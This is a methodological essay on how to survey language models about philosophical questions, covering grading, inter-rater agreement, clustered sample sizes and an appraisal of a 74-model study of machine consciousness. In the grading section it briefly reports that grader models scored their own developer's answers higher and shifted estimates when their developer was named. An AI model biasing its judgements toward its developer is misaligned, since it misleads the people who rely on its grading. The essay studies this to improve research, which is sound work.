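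If a model's answers change when it is told not to hedge, the change may have another cause. In Šekrst's study, the released OLMo model answered "Are you conscious?" with 23 denials and 2 claims to be conscious. When the prompt forbade hedging and asked for one word, the model gave 15 denials, 9 claims and one answer that fitted neither category. Removing hedges can't explain the change, because none of the original 25 answers had hedged. The one-word limit may have cut off the familiar opening "As an AI language model" and with it the denial that usually follows. A study should therefore test the ban on hedging and the limit on length separately.

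OLMo hardly ever hedged in the other frames either. Šekrst counted 12 hedges in 1,250 answers from the released model, although the count covers only the first 300 characters of each. Training a model to be an assistant evidently isn't enough to make it hedge about consciousness. If a developer has asked for uncertainty, as Anthropic has, a model's "I don't know" may be as much a trained response as OLMo's "I do not", though it may also be correct.

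A probability can also be a trained phrase, if the model always gives "around 15%". As with Newcomb's problem, a researcher can test for this by changing something that should affect the answer. The researcher can ask how likely the model is to be conscious, first assuming that consciousness requires a living body, and then assuming that any system that monitors its own states is conscious. The first probability should be close to zero and the second much higher. If the model gives 15% in both cases, its answer doesn't depend on the assumption.

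### Choosing a test

Each test rules out an explanation only when it gives a particular result, and several need more access than most researchers have.

| Test | What it can rule out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Change a premise that should matter | That the answer is a fixed phrase, if it changes as it should | Ordinary use of the model |
| Ask at each stage of training | That post-training created the stance, if the base model already has it | Released checkpoints, and ideally the training text |
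| Remove the chat template | That the answer rests only on the question's content, if it changes | A model the researcher can run directly |
| Compare developers | That one developer's choices explain the stance, if unrelated models share it | Ordinary use of many models |
| Train in a new stance or character | That argument ratings depend on it, if they stay the same item by item | Permission to fine-tune, plus control models |
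| Insert an error in the trace | That the trace has no influence, if the answer follows the error more often than chance | An editable trace, which usually means an open model |
| Ask the question in both directions | That the answer is consistent, if the model says "yes" to both | Ordinary use of the model |
| Compare hedges with probabilities | That hedging tracks the model's stated uncertainty, if the two are unrelated | Ordinary use of the model |

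## Scoring the answers and counting the models

Most of these tests compare percentages, such as the share of realist answers before and after a change to the prompt. To get a percentage, a researcher has to sort the answers into categories and decide what counts as one observation. Sorting the answers badly can make the percentage wrong, and counting the observations badly may make it look far more precise than it is, even if the percentage itself doesn't change.

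### Sorting free text

Suppose models answer "Are there objective moral facts?" in their own words. A researcher could sort the answers like this:

| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, even if the answer hedges | "I lean towards yes. Cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it." |
| Anti-realist | No moral claims are true in that way | "Moral claims are true only relative to a culture." |
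| It depends | The answer differs between readings of the question | "Yes if 'objective' means widely shared, no if it means independent of all minds." |
| Undecided | The model weighs the question and reaches no view | "The arguments seem about equally strong to me." |
| Refusal | The model declines to take a position | "As an AI, I don't take sides on this." |
| Unusable | The answer breaks off or is about something else | "Morality has a long history, beginning with" |

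The researcher should write these rules before reading the study's answers. Someone who has seen the results can draw the line between "realist" and "undecided" wherever it makes them look neater, perhaps without noticing. A pilot helps show which categories the study needs. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends refining a grader model's instructions on one set of hand-coded answers and checking them on a separate set.

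Refusals and "it depends" answers should be included in the results. If a model gives 45 realist answers, 15 anti-realist answers and 40 refusals, dropping the refusals gives it the same 75% realist score as a model that never refuses and picks realism 75 times out of 100. Many "it depends" answers may mean that the question is ambiguous.

When Shi and Haupt had models imitate 277 philosophers, they counted refusals and unreadable answers as missing data. The share of missing answers ranged from 30% to 64% across models and was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report being able to read every answer from the commercial models, so Claude's missing answers were presumably refusals. Their comparison of variance therefore uses only the questions each model answered.

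### Choosing and blinding the graders

Graders should not know which model wrote an answer or which condition it came from. In an experiment from *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the chance that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence, in prompts that named one of six companies. Claude Opus 4.8's estimate was 1 to 5 percentage points higher when the company was its own developer, depending on the wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 10 points lower in one wording, and the GPT models showed no consistent bias. The experiment tested estimates rather than grading, and most of the shifts were small, but removing names from answers takes almost no effort.

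The grader still needs to see the question, because a bare "No" means opposite things after "Are there moral facts?" and "Are there no moral facts?" It doesn't need to know which versions the study compares. Style may also give a model away, so it is worth testing the blinding by asking the graders to guess which model wrote each answer in a sample. The blinding worked if their guesses are no better than chance.

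A grader may favor answers that resemble its own. In *League of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI models scored answers from OpenAI models 79.9 on average and other answers 70.9, while DeepSeek models showed no clear gap. The OpenAI answers may have been better. Checking how other developers' graders scored the same answers would show how much of the nine-point gap was favoritism.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a related problem on questions with right answers. A grader that marks by its own answer will pass a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. Graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. In a philosophy survey, this could inflate scores on competence questions, such as what causal decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem.

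Using graders from several developers makes favoritism easier to detect, but they add less independent judgement than the same number of independent graders would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Together, the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent graders. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced this to 1.9. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

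Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent graders. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the correlations among 13 graders imply that a panel of such models, of any size, would be equivalent to at most about two independent ones. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families, Gemma and Qwen.

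Having one model grade every answer ten times is an even weaker safeguard. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models repeatedly judge whether an answer matched a reference answer. On a set where half the answers were right and half were wrong, ten repeated ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

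Human graders should score at least a random sample of answers from every model and condition, because a grader model's errors can look like findings. For example, if a grader model labels a fifth of all hedged realist answers "undecided", a prompt that makes models hedge more will appear to make them less realist.

### What agreement between graders shows

Two graders will agree on some answers by luck, especially if most answers fall into one category. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond that. Here two graders have each sorted the same 100 answers, using only three categories to keep the table small:

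| | B: realist | B: anti-realist | B: no position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: realist | 48 | 1 | 11 | 60 |
| A: anti-realist | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A: no position | 2 | 1 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 48 + 8 + 27 = 83 answers. If each had assigned categories at random, in the same proportions as in the totals, they would have agreed on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 43% of answers. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could have been:

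κ = (0.83 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.70

The table is more useful than the number because it shows where the graders disagree. Grader A called 11 answers realist that grader B put under "no position". Those answers are probably hedged, and a clearer rule about hedging would remove most of the disagreement.

Kappa can be low even when graders rarely disagree. If two graders each label 95 of 100 answers as refusals and agree on 92, chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, and kappa is only 0.16. Studies should therefore also report the raw agreement and the full table of the two graders' labels.

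A high kappa shows that graders apply the categories consistently, but not that the categories are right. Suppose graders had to label an answer "realist" if it said that some moral claims are true. They would all give that label to "Slavery is wrong, and that is true because our culture rejects it", which is a relativist answer. Kappa could be 1 even though the table counted relativists as realists. Huang's two grader models agreed on 99.3% of their moral dilemmas, but that figure alone could not have revealed such a mistake.

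A researcher can test the categories by mixing in answers whose position is known, such as passages written for the purpose by a realist, a relativist and someone who rejects the question. Philosophers from both sides can also check a sample and say whether the position's own defenders would accept the label.

### Runs are not respondents

Suppose a study asks 40 models the same question five times each and reports *n* = 200. As a sample of models, those 200 answers are more like answers from 40 philosophers who each filled in the questionnaire five times. If the study were about a single model, 200 fresh conversations would count as 200 observations of how that model answers.

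*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a researcher analyses 1,000 outputs from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants. Lin calls this pseudoreplication. It is hard to spot because, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, it narrows the interval around the estimate without changing the estimate.

The 40 models are also not independent respondents, because they learned from much of the same text and some are versions of one another. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs among 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, pairs among 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same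 developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people instead. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at .74 to .82, whereas correlations among human forecasters are typically .1 to .3. But the human figures come from other research, and a surprising event pushes everyone's errors in the same direction, so the choice of questions may account for part of the gap.

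The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests is weaker than it first appeared. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 such requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request tend to score high regardless of their content. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% passed the 80% mark that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Answers in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some real resemblance remains. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models compared it to a river.

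Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study had no human answers for comparison. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett, who made this comparison on standard creativity tests and found that models' answers were much more alike than people's.

Opinions and values resemble philosophical positions more than metaphors do. In the *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), models from the same developer made the same choice 76.8% of the time, and models from different developers 72.2%. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that models' leanings on opinion questions correlated more strongly within a family than across families. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose between responses to cultural conflicts, and models from one developer tended to cluster together. But Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were about as close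 as two versions of Meta's Llama. Pate and colleagues found no general rule in their political experiments, where only the two Mistral models consistently resembled each other. A study should therefore use its own data to estimate how similar its models' answers are.

### The design effect

Statisticians have a standard correction for answers that come in clusters, such as pupils in the same school. Let *m* be the number of answers in each cluster and *r* the correlation between two answers in the same cluster. If *r* is 0, the answers are independent, and if *r* is 1, they are always the same. The design effect is

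1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

and the effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for yes-no answers from the variance of an average. If a share *p* of answers is "yes", each answer has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *m* independent answers would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. But each answer has a covariance of *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) with each of the other *m* − 1 answers in its cluster, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Kohli's figure comes from the same formula. With nine graders and a mean correlation of 0.39 between their errors, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) is about 2.2.

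Now take the 40 models with five runs each, and suppose that they come from 8 developers with 5 models apiece. All five runs of each model agree, and the correlation between models from the same developer is 0.5. The correction has two steps:

- Runs: *m* = 5 and *r* = 1, so the design effect is 5, and the 200 answers are worth 200/5 = 40.
- Models: *m* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 40 models are worth 40/3, or about 13.

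At an even split, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which is 7 percentage points for 200 independent answers but 27 points for 13. With the 27-point margin, a result of 60% realist answers would not show that most models favor realism, since a majority against it would still fall within the margin. With only 8 developers, statisticians would normally replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier (2.36), which widens the margin to about 32 points.

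Adding more models from the same developers hardly raises the effective number. With *r* = 0.5, the models from one developer count as at most 1/*r* = 2 independent ones, however many there are. An uneven split between developers lowers the effective number further. If one developer supplies 19 of the 40 models and the other seven supply 3 each, it falls to about 7.

To estimate *r*, a researcher can compare how often models agree within and across developers:

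*r* = (agreement within − agreement across) / (1 − agreement across)

If models from different developers agree half the time, a correlation *r* of 0.5 means that models from the same developer agree 75% of the time. The agreement rates in the *Deep Value Benchmark* give a correlation of (0.768 − 0.722)/(1 − 0.722), or about 0.17. At that value, the 40 models would count as about 24 independent models, and the margin of error would be 20 points. The correlation may be different for philosophical items, so it makes sense to report the margin for several values of *r*.

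This correction covers only the extra resemblance within a developer. It misses any resemblance that all eight developers' models share, such as a stance learned from the same books, and no calculation on the answers to one item can tell shared sources from separate reasoning. (Nor does a strong correlation always mean a shared fault. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that its five models were worth 1.6 independent evaluations, but it compared their raw votes, so five models that were all correct would have looked dependent too.)

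### When no model gives an answer

In one survey of 74 models, no model gave a particular answer. When this happens, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is useless because a small sample can easily miss a rare answer.

Suppose that a share *q* of all models would give the answer. The chance that one randomly chosen model doesn't give it is 1 − *q*, and the chance that none of *n* independent models does is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance drops to 5%:

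(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If *q* were any higher, a sample with no such answer would turn up less than 5% of the time. For the study above, the bound depends heavily on what counts as an observation:

| What the study counts | *n* | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 200 | 1.5% |
| Every model | 40 | 7% |
| Effective number of models | 13 | 21% |
| Every developer | 8 | 31% |

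So about a fifth of models could give the answer even though none in the sample did. The 21% is approximate because the design effect describes variance, not the probability of observing a zero. The researcher also has to estimate *r* from other items, since it can't be estimated from an item on which every model behaves alike. Counting developers instead of models gives the safest bound because it assumes that models from the same developer never differ.

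### Is there a population of models?

All these intervals assume that the models are a random sample from some population, but researchers test only the ones they have heard of, can afford and can access.

A researcher could define the population as a specific list, such as every model that one service offered on a given date. If the researcher tests them all, the result has no sampling error for that list, and 24 realists out of 40 is 60%. But the list may include six versions of one model and only one version of another that has a hundred times as many users. The population could instead be the models that developers might build with current methods. That is closer to what people mean by "language models believe in moral facts", but there is no list of such models to sample from, and the methods keep changing.

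Lin advises treating comparisons among very few models as descriptions of those models only. He considers all the usual methods for clustered data highly unreliable with fewer than about five models. He suggests generalising over questions instead, because a researcher can define a set of possible questions and sample from it. Milička (2024) takes a stricter view in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, arguing that the claim that "large language models can" do something means only that someone has found a character, based on one particular model, that can do it.

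I think most studies should report each model separately, with an interval that reflects variation across repeated runs and question wordings. Readers usually want to know about a model they use, and an average over 40 models changes whenever the researcher adds another version of Qwen. An overall percentage is useful for claims about models in general, such as that they agree on questions that divide philosophers. It should be reported with the number of developers and a second percentage that gives each developer equal weight.

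### What to fix in advance and what to publish

Asking a model another question costs almost nothing, so researchers can easily try many prompts and report only the one that worked. Testing 40 models on 40 questions gives 1,600 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 80 would look significant by chance even if there were no real differences. Lin recommends registering a plan before collecting data, with one or a few main comparisons, a correction if there is more than one, and everything else labeled exploratory. The plan should also specify the categories, how refusals are treated, the unit of analysis, and either the number of runs or a rule for stopping, such as when the interval is narrow enough.

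A study should then publish enough for someone else to repeat it:

- the exact version of each model and the date of every run. "GPT-4" is not enough, because versions of it from March and June 2023 performed very differently on some tests
- the system prompt, or a statement that the study used an app whose system prompt is hidden
- the temperature, token limit and reasoning setting, and whether the model had memory or web search
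- every prompt, including those tried and abandoned
- every answer in full, with any reasoning trace, before any software has sorted it
- the graders' instructions and each grader's label for each answer

The full answers also help to catch technical mistakes. Lin warns that some research software stores a reply and returns it when the same prompt is sent again. Five answers that match word for word may therefore come from a single run, but a table of labels would only make the model look very consistent. Developers also withdraw old models, and once nobody can rerun the study, the published answers are the only way to check it.

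## Appraising one study of 74 models on machine consciousness

In February 2026, Brian Gallagher, who heads the Isle of Man company LEMA Logic, published the Komo Project's *The 0% Defense*. The study is a good test case because it combines self-report with argument evaluation, and its prompts, answers and grading code are public. Gallagher concludes that models deny having experience because they were trained to, and that confident denial can't be logically defended.

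The study is self-published and has not been peer reviewed. The Komo Project's *Questions People Ask* calls peer review "a process, not a finish line". Independent replications or critiques are hard to find. Three of the participating models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also helped design the study. They would not have recognised their own work, because a model in a new conversation doesn't remember earlier ones, but models may write arguments that other models find convincing. The Komo Project replies that its co-designers would have noticed a rigged question, but they could easily miss a flaw that models in general miss.

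### Design and results

Gallagher gave 11 prompts to 74 models from 25 companies. Each model answered each prompt five times at temperature 0.2, for a total of 4,070 queries. According to the final protocol, the Komo Project's *Session 29 Unified Study*, five prompts ask for a verdict on confident denial, two ask for a categorical answer about experience, two ask for a probability, and two contain flawed arguments.

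The categorical and probability prompts form a matched set. They ask about "you" or about "LLMs like you" (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | "You" | "LLMs like you" |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering "definitive no" | 83.3% (79.5–86.8) | 38.5% (33.5–43.5) |
| Average probability of experience | 16.4% (13.9–19.0) | 11.8% (11.0–12.7) |

The other main results are the verdicts on confident denial:

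| Prompt | Denial unjustified | Qualified answer | Denial justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 40.5% | 50.0% | 9.5% |
| No argument, after a preamble that favours denial | 33.6% | 56.1% | 10.3% |
| "Can this be confidently answered?" | 91.0% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Five premises against denial | 87.7% | 12.3% | 0% |
| A full debate | 40.6% | 47.8% | 11.7% |

This design is better than most because many surveys of models include neither matched referents nor flawed arguments. The grading also looks sound for the simplest answers. Claude Sonnet 4 graded every answer, and three other models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also graded a random tenth. All four agreed perfectly on the self-reports and probabilities. A tenth is only about 37 answers per prompt, so the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 8%, but that is too low to explain the main results.

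The wording of the surrounding text is less well controlled. Every query included a notice that participation was voluntary and that the model could decline, which implies that its consent might matter. No model declined. Because the notice was in every query, the data can't show whether it influenced the answers. The denial-friendly preamble raised support for denial by only 0.8 percentage points, which The Komo Project cites as evidence that framing hardly matters, but it also reduced outright rejection of denial by 6.9 points.

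### What changes with "you"

The 44.8-point difference in denials is the study's best result. The published intervals wrongly treat all 370 answers to each prompt as independent, but the intervals for the two prompts still don't overlap after correcting for this. Counting each of the 74 models as one observation gives intervals of about 75% to 92% for "you" and 27% to 50% for "LLMs like you". Counting each of the 25 companies as one observation gives about 68% to 99% and 18% to 59%.

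The Komo Project explains the difference by saying that "you" triggers a trained denial, while "LLMs" triggers analysis. If so, "you" should also lower the probability of experience, but the average was higher for "you" than for "LLMs".

A few very high answers may have raised the average for the "you" prompt, though. The widths of the intervals imply a standard deviation of about 25 points for that prompt and only 8 for "LLMs like you". If 5% of the answers about "you" were near 100% and the rest averaged 11.8%, the overall average would be about 16%. On a separate dashboard, *Asking AI models to estimate the probability of their own consciousness*, Kimi K2 gave one such answer, putting its probability of being conscious at 99–100% in the last of five runs and 0–5% in the other four. The median for each prompt would show whether "you" raises or lowers the typical estimate.

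Kaiser and Enderby allowed only "Yes" or "No" and found no stronger denial when the question was about "you" than when it was about language models. Gallagher's categories also included "uncertain", so the simplest explanation of both studies is that "LLMs like you" makes a model more likely to call the question open, without making it rate experience as more probable. That answer might come from analysis, but it might also be a trained response, since "nobody knows whether language models are conscious" is as familiar a phrase as "I am not conscious".

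The study presents two further findings as evidence that the denials are trained. The first is that every Claude model answered "uncertain" in all five runs, while other companies' models mostly said no. This suggests that training shapes the answers, but Anthropic asks its models to express uncertainty, so the pattern gives no reason to distrust only the denials.

The other is that 76% of the models mentioned training or company policy in their answers. "I was trained to say this" may be a learned phrase, just as "I have no feelings" may be. The protocol also lists "constraint acknowledgement" as a measure for the "you" prompt but not for the "LLMs like you" prompt. It is unclear from the protocol whether the "you" prompt asked for this acknowledgement. If it did, the mentions weren't spontaneous, and the two prompts differed in more than what they referred to.

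Base models also show large framing effects, so a researcher would have to test them with both the "you" and "LLMs like you" prompts before attributing the difference in responses to post-training.

### Saying no at 20%

GPT-5 said that it had no subjective experience, but put the probability for systems like itself at 20.8%. The Komo Project treats this as a conflict between a trained answer and a reasoned one. But someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of rain may well answer "no" when asked whether it will rain. The label "definitive no" may exaggerate the conflict, because the only other categories were "uncertain" and "definitive yes", so even a plain "no" would be classed as definitive. GPT-5's flat denial does sound more certain than 79%, so there is some tension, but overstating confidence is common and does not require two separate sources for the answers.

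The Komo Project adds that the models that deny most firmly give the highest probabilities. It supports this with a table of eight models, in which six deniers average 23.5% and Claude Opus 4.6, which answered "uncertain", gives 15%. The study's own averages show that these six are unusual. Across all the models, the average probability was 11.8%, and 83.3% of the self-reports were denials. Even if every other self-report had gone with a probability of zero, the average for the denials could be at most

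11.8% / 0.833 = 14.2%

which is below the figure for Opus 4.6. Most of the highest probabilities will come from deniers in any case, simply because most models deny. The individual figures are also unstable. In the pilot study, the Komo Project's *6 Ways to Ask About AI Experience* (2026), Opus 4.6 gave 35%. The pilot report also concedes that a low probability is compatible with rejecting confident denial, so a model can coherently say "probably not" and "we can't be sure".

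### What the zero counts

The headline comes from a single prompt, the Komo Project's *Logic Evaluation*. Its five premises are roughly these:

1. Anyone who dismisses a model's reports of experience as pattern matching has already assumed that it has none.
2. We have no principled reason to think that experience requires biology.
3. Training makes models deny experience whether or not they have it, so their denials are not evidence.
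4. Nobody can give non-behavioural evidence that anything feels good or bad to a system, even for rats or other people.
5. Affirming and denying experience require the same access to the facts. If denial feels safer, that is an effect of training.

The conclusion is that the question is "structurally underdetermined" and confident denial is unjustified. (The study's summary also mentions the lack of a proven theory of consciousness, but none of the five premises says this.)

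The first four premises address only some of the reasons for denial. Two months earlier, for example, *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) had argued that current models aren't conscious because consciousness requires continual learning. That argument may fail, but it doesn't depend on self-reports or biology. The fifth premise, that there is no more evidence for denial than for affirmation, covers the remaining reasons. If it is true, neither position deserves confidence, since they can't both be right. But anyone who thinks the evidence favours denial will already reject this premise, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion.

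Other premises are also disputable. Rats have brains much like ours, which is evidence about their feelings that doesn't come from their behaviour. The claim that training makes models deny experience doesn't fit the study's own result for Claude.

The verdicts need not reflect any of this, because the prompt asks whether the conclusion *follows* from the premises. A firm denier could say yes and still reject the fifth premise. The prompt then asks for "support", "qualified" or "reject" on the statement that confident denial is unjustified, so one verdict has to cover both the inference and the conclusion. No answer chose "reject", but the prompt never asks a model to defend denial, so this result does not show that a model that tried would fail. It also does not show that "zero models could find a flaw", as the Komo Project puts it, because 12.3% of the answers were "qualified", the prompt's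 verdict for conclusions that are partly supported but overstated.

The verdicts may also reflect how Gallagher arrived at the premises. They come from a debate in which Claude Opus 4.6 argued GPT-5.2 out of its confident denial. In the Komo Project's *Council Session 23*, 69 models then assessed the debate's seven arguments. They most criticised the "monitoring collapse", the argument that GPT-5.2's other denials about itself are doubtful because it denied having access to its internal states while visibly keeping track of its own concessions. About 19 of the 22 models that responded to this argument called it a category error. The five-premise version omits it and keeps arguments that had already persuaded one model, so a zero from a similar group of models is much less surprising.

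The size of the group doesn't make the zero as secure as it looks. By the formula for zero counts, the 95% upper bound on the share that would reject the statement is:

- 0.8% if all 370 answers are independent
- 4.0% if only the 74 models are
- 11.3% if only the 25 companies are

The Komo Project stresses that the result appeared 370 times in a row. But a temperature of 0.2 suppresses uncommon answers. If a model would reject the statement 10% of the time at temperature 1, and its verdict depended on a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.2 would raise the odds against rejection from 9 to 1 to 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real verdicts follow a paragraph or more of text. Still, five runs at this temperature are a poor way to look for a minority view.

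### Why the debate gave a different result

When models saw the full debate, 11.7% of the answers defended confident denial. The Komo Project says the logic was the same but the debate format gave the models ways to avoid it. However, the debate prompt, *Council Session*, contains two more arguments than the five-premise version, including the monitoring collapse. It ends with the bolder position that the question may be permanently unanswerable and that models deserve provisional moral consideration. The models also had to give the strongest counter-argument, the weakest step in the reasoning and anything that could sustain confident denial. Any of these differences could explain the 11.7%.

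Models rejected confident denial outright in 40.6% of answers with the debate and 40.5% without any argument, so the seven arguments had little net effect when models were told to look for weaknesses. The share rose to 87.7% only when models were asked whether a conclusion followed from five selected premises.

The pilot study found the opposite effect. In single runs of 69 models, 91.3% rejected confident denial outright when they saw no argument, and only 66.7% did after the stripped-down argument. The Komo Project concluded that arguments make models more careful rather than more agreeable, and said its "most robust finding" was that no model defended denial. In the main study, the stripped-down argument made models far more agreeable, and 9.5% defended denial when they saw no argument. Wording may explain the reversal. *Session 29*, an earlier plan from the Komo Project, called for verdicts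 on the opposite statement, that confident denial *is* justified. A tendency to agree would shift results in opposite directions under the two wordings, so the study should have run each prompt with both.

### What the flawed arguments test

In one control, 97.8% of the answers rejected seven bad arguments for machine consciousness, such as the claim that a system as complex as a brain must be conscious. This shows that the models don't agree with everything a researcher shows them. It doesn't show that they are even-handed, because all seven arguments favour consciousness, and a model trained to deny it would reject them whatever their quality.

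The prompt in the Komo Project's *Logic Evaluation* of these arguments also makes rejection easy by instructing models to find flaws, give a counter-argument and identify where the logic fails. The five-premise prompt mentions flaws too, but adds that finding no significant issues is "a perfectly valid response". A model might find flaws under the first prompt that it would miss under the second.

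For the other control, Gallagher inserted a false comparison into the full debate. The altered argument is that evolution produced experience and training is equivalent to evolution, so we should expect training to produce experience too. The Komo Project reports that 77% caught the mistake "without being told to look". The prompt, the Komo Project's *Logic Evaluation*, doesn't reveal that a mistake was planted, but its first question is whether the reasoning has flaws. Some answers that flagged a problem without identifying it exactly also counted as successes.

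The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which is how often models object to the same argument when the false comparison isn't there. A grader could measure this with the unaltered debate, which uses nearly the same text and the same questions. If 40% of models object there, the planted mistake accounts for only 37 of the 77 percentage points.

Earlier results give another reason for caution. In Council Session 23, the Komo Project itself had argued that "evolution is training data" and that this removes the line between human drives and trained behaviour. Of the models that gave a clear verdict, 46 accepted this argument, 2 accepted it in part and none rejected it. Its conclusion is weaker than that of the planted argument, but the two rely on a similar comparison. Models that object to the comparison in one setting and accept it in another may be responding partly to the prompt's instructions.

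### Three missing controls

The Komo Project did test arguments for denial earlier, in *We Gave 69 AI Models the Best Case for Denying AI Experience* (2026). One model endorsed confident denial, seven explicitly rejected it, and the other 61 fell in between. The project describes this as 68 of 69 models pushing back. It also counts qualified answers in the five-premise test as failures to defend denial, so a qualified answer counts against denial whichever side the arguments support. Because the earlier test used what the project considered the strongest arguments for denial, it can't show whether models notice bad ones.

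Three additions would make the headline result much easier to interpret.

A researcher could test the argument by giving models the same premises about a thermostat with a recorded voice, which its maker programmed to say "I feel nothing". The maker would have programmed the denial whether or not the thermostat felt anything, so the denial is not evidence. The premises about biology, non-behavioural evidence and equal access hardly need changing. If 87.7% of answers also agree that we can't confidently deny experience to the thermostat, the original result reflects the form of the argument, not anything special about AI. If most answers reject that conclusion, their reasons should show what evidence the five premises leave out. The researcher should ask separately whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them.

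A parallel argument against confident affirmation could change the third premise to "Models learn from human text, so they may claim to have experience whether or not they have any" and conclude that confident affirmation is unjustified. I expect nearly every model would accept this argument. The study would then have found that models accept uncertainty in both directions, and a headline about "0% defence" of machine consciousness would be just as accurate.

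**Flawed arguments for denial.** Here are three that match some of the flawed arguments for consciousness:

- Nobody has proved that language models have experience, so they have none.
- Most people think that language models have no experience, so they have none.
- Each calculation in a model is unconscious, so the whole model must be.

If models reject flawed arguments against consciousness as often as flawed arguments for it when given the same instructions, that would be good evidence that they are even-handed. Including a valid argument on each side, as in the matched design, would also show whether they reject everything when asked to look for flaws.

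### Which claims survive

The Komo Project also claims that its results refute the "stochastic parrot", a 2021 label for language models as systems that recombine patterns of text without understanding them. In *The Stochastic Parrot Is Dead*, Gallagher and Claude Opus 4.6 write that a parrot would answer questions about "you" and "LLMs like you" the same way. But different text usually follows those phrases, so we should expect a system that only continued patterns to respond differently. The planted fallacies are also familiar, and asking for flaws prompts the usual objections. Models may well do more than recombine patterns, but these tests can't show whether they do.

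| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Models deny experience more often for "you" than for "LLMs like you" | Yes, for these models and prompts |
| Training influences what models say about their experience | Yes, the differences between companies support it |
| The denial is trained and the answer about "LLMs" is reasoned | No, either could be trained |
| The firmest deniers give the highest probabilities | No, the eight examples are unrepresentative |
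| No answer rejected the conclusion of the five-premise prompt | Yes, as a count of verdicts |
| Confident denial is logically indefensible | No, that depends on the premises and on arguments the prompt left out |
| Models judge arguments about consciousness even-handedly | Not tested |
| The "stochastic parrot" idea is dead | No, a pattern-matching system could produce the same results |
| Models' self-reports are weak evidence about their experience in either direction | Yes, though there were good reasons to think so before the study |
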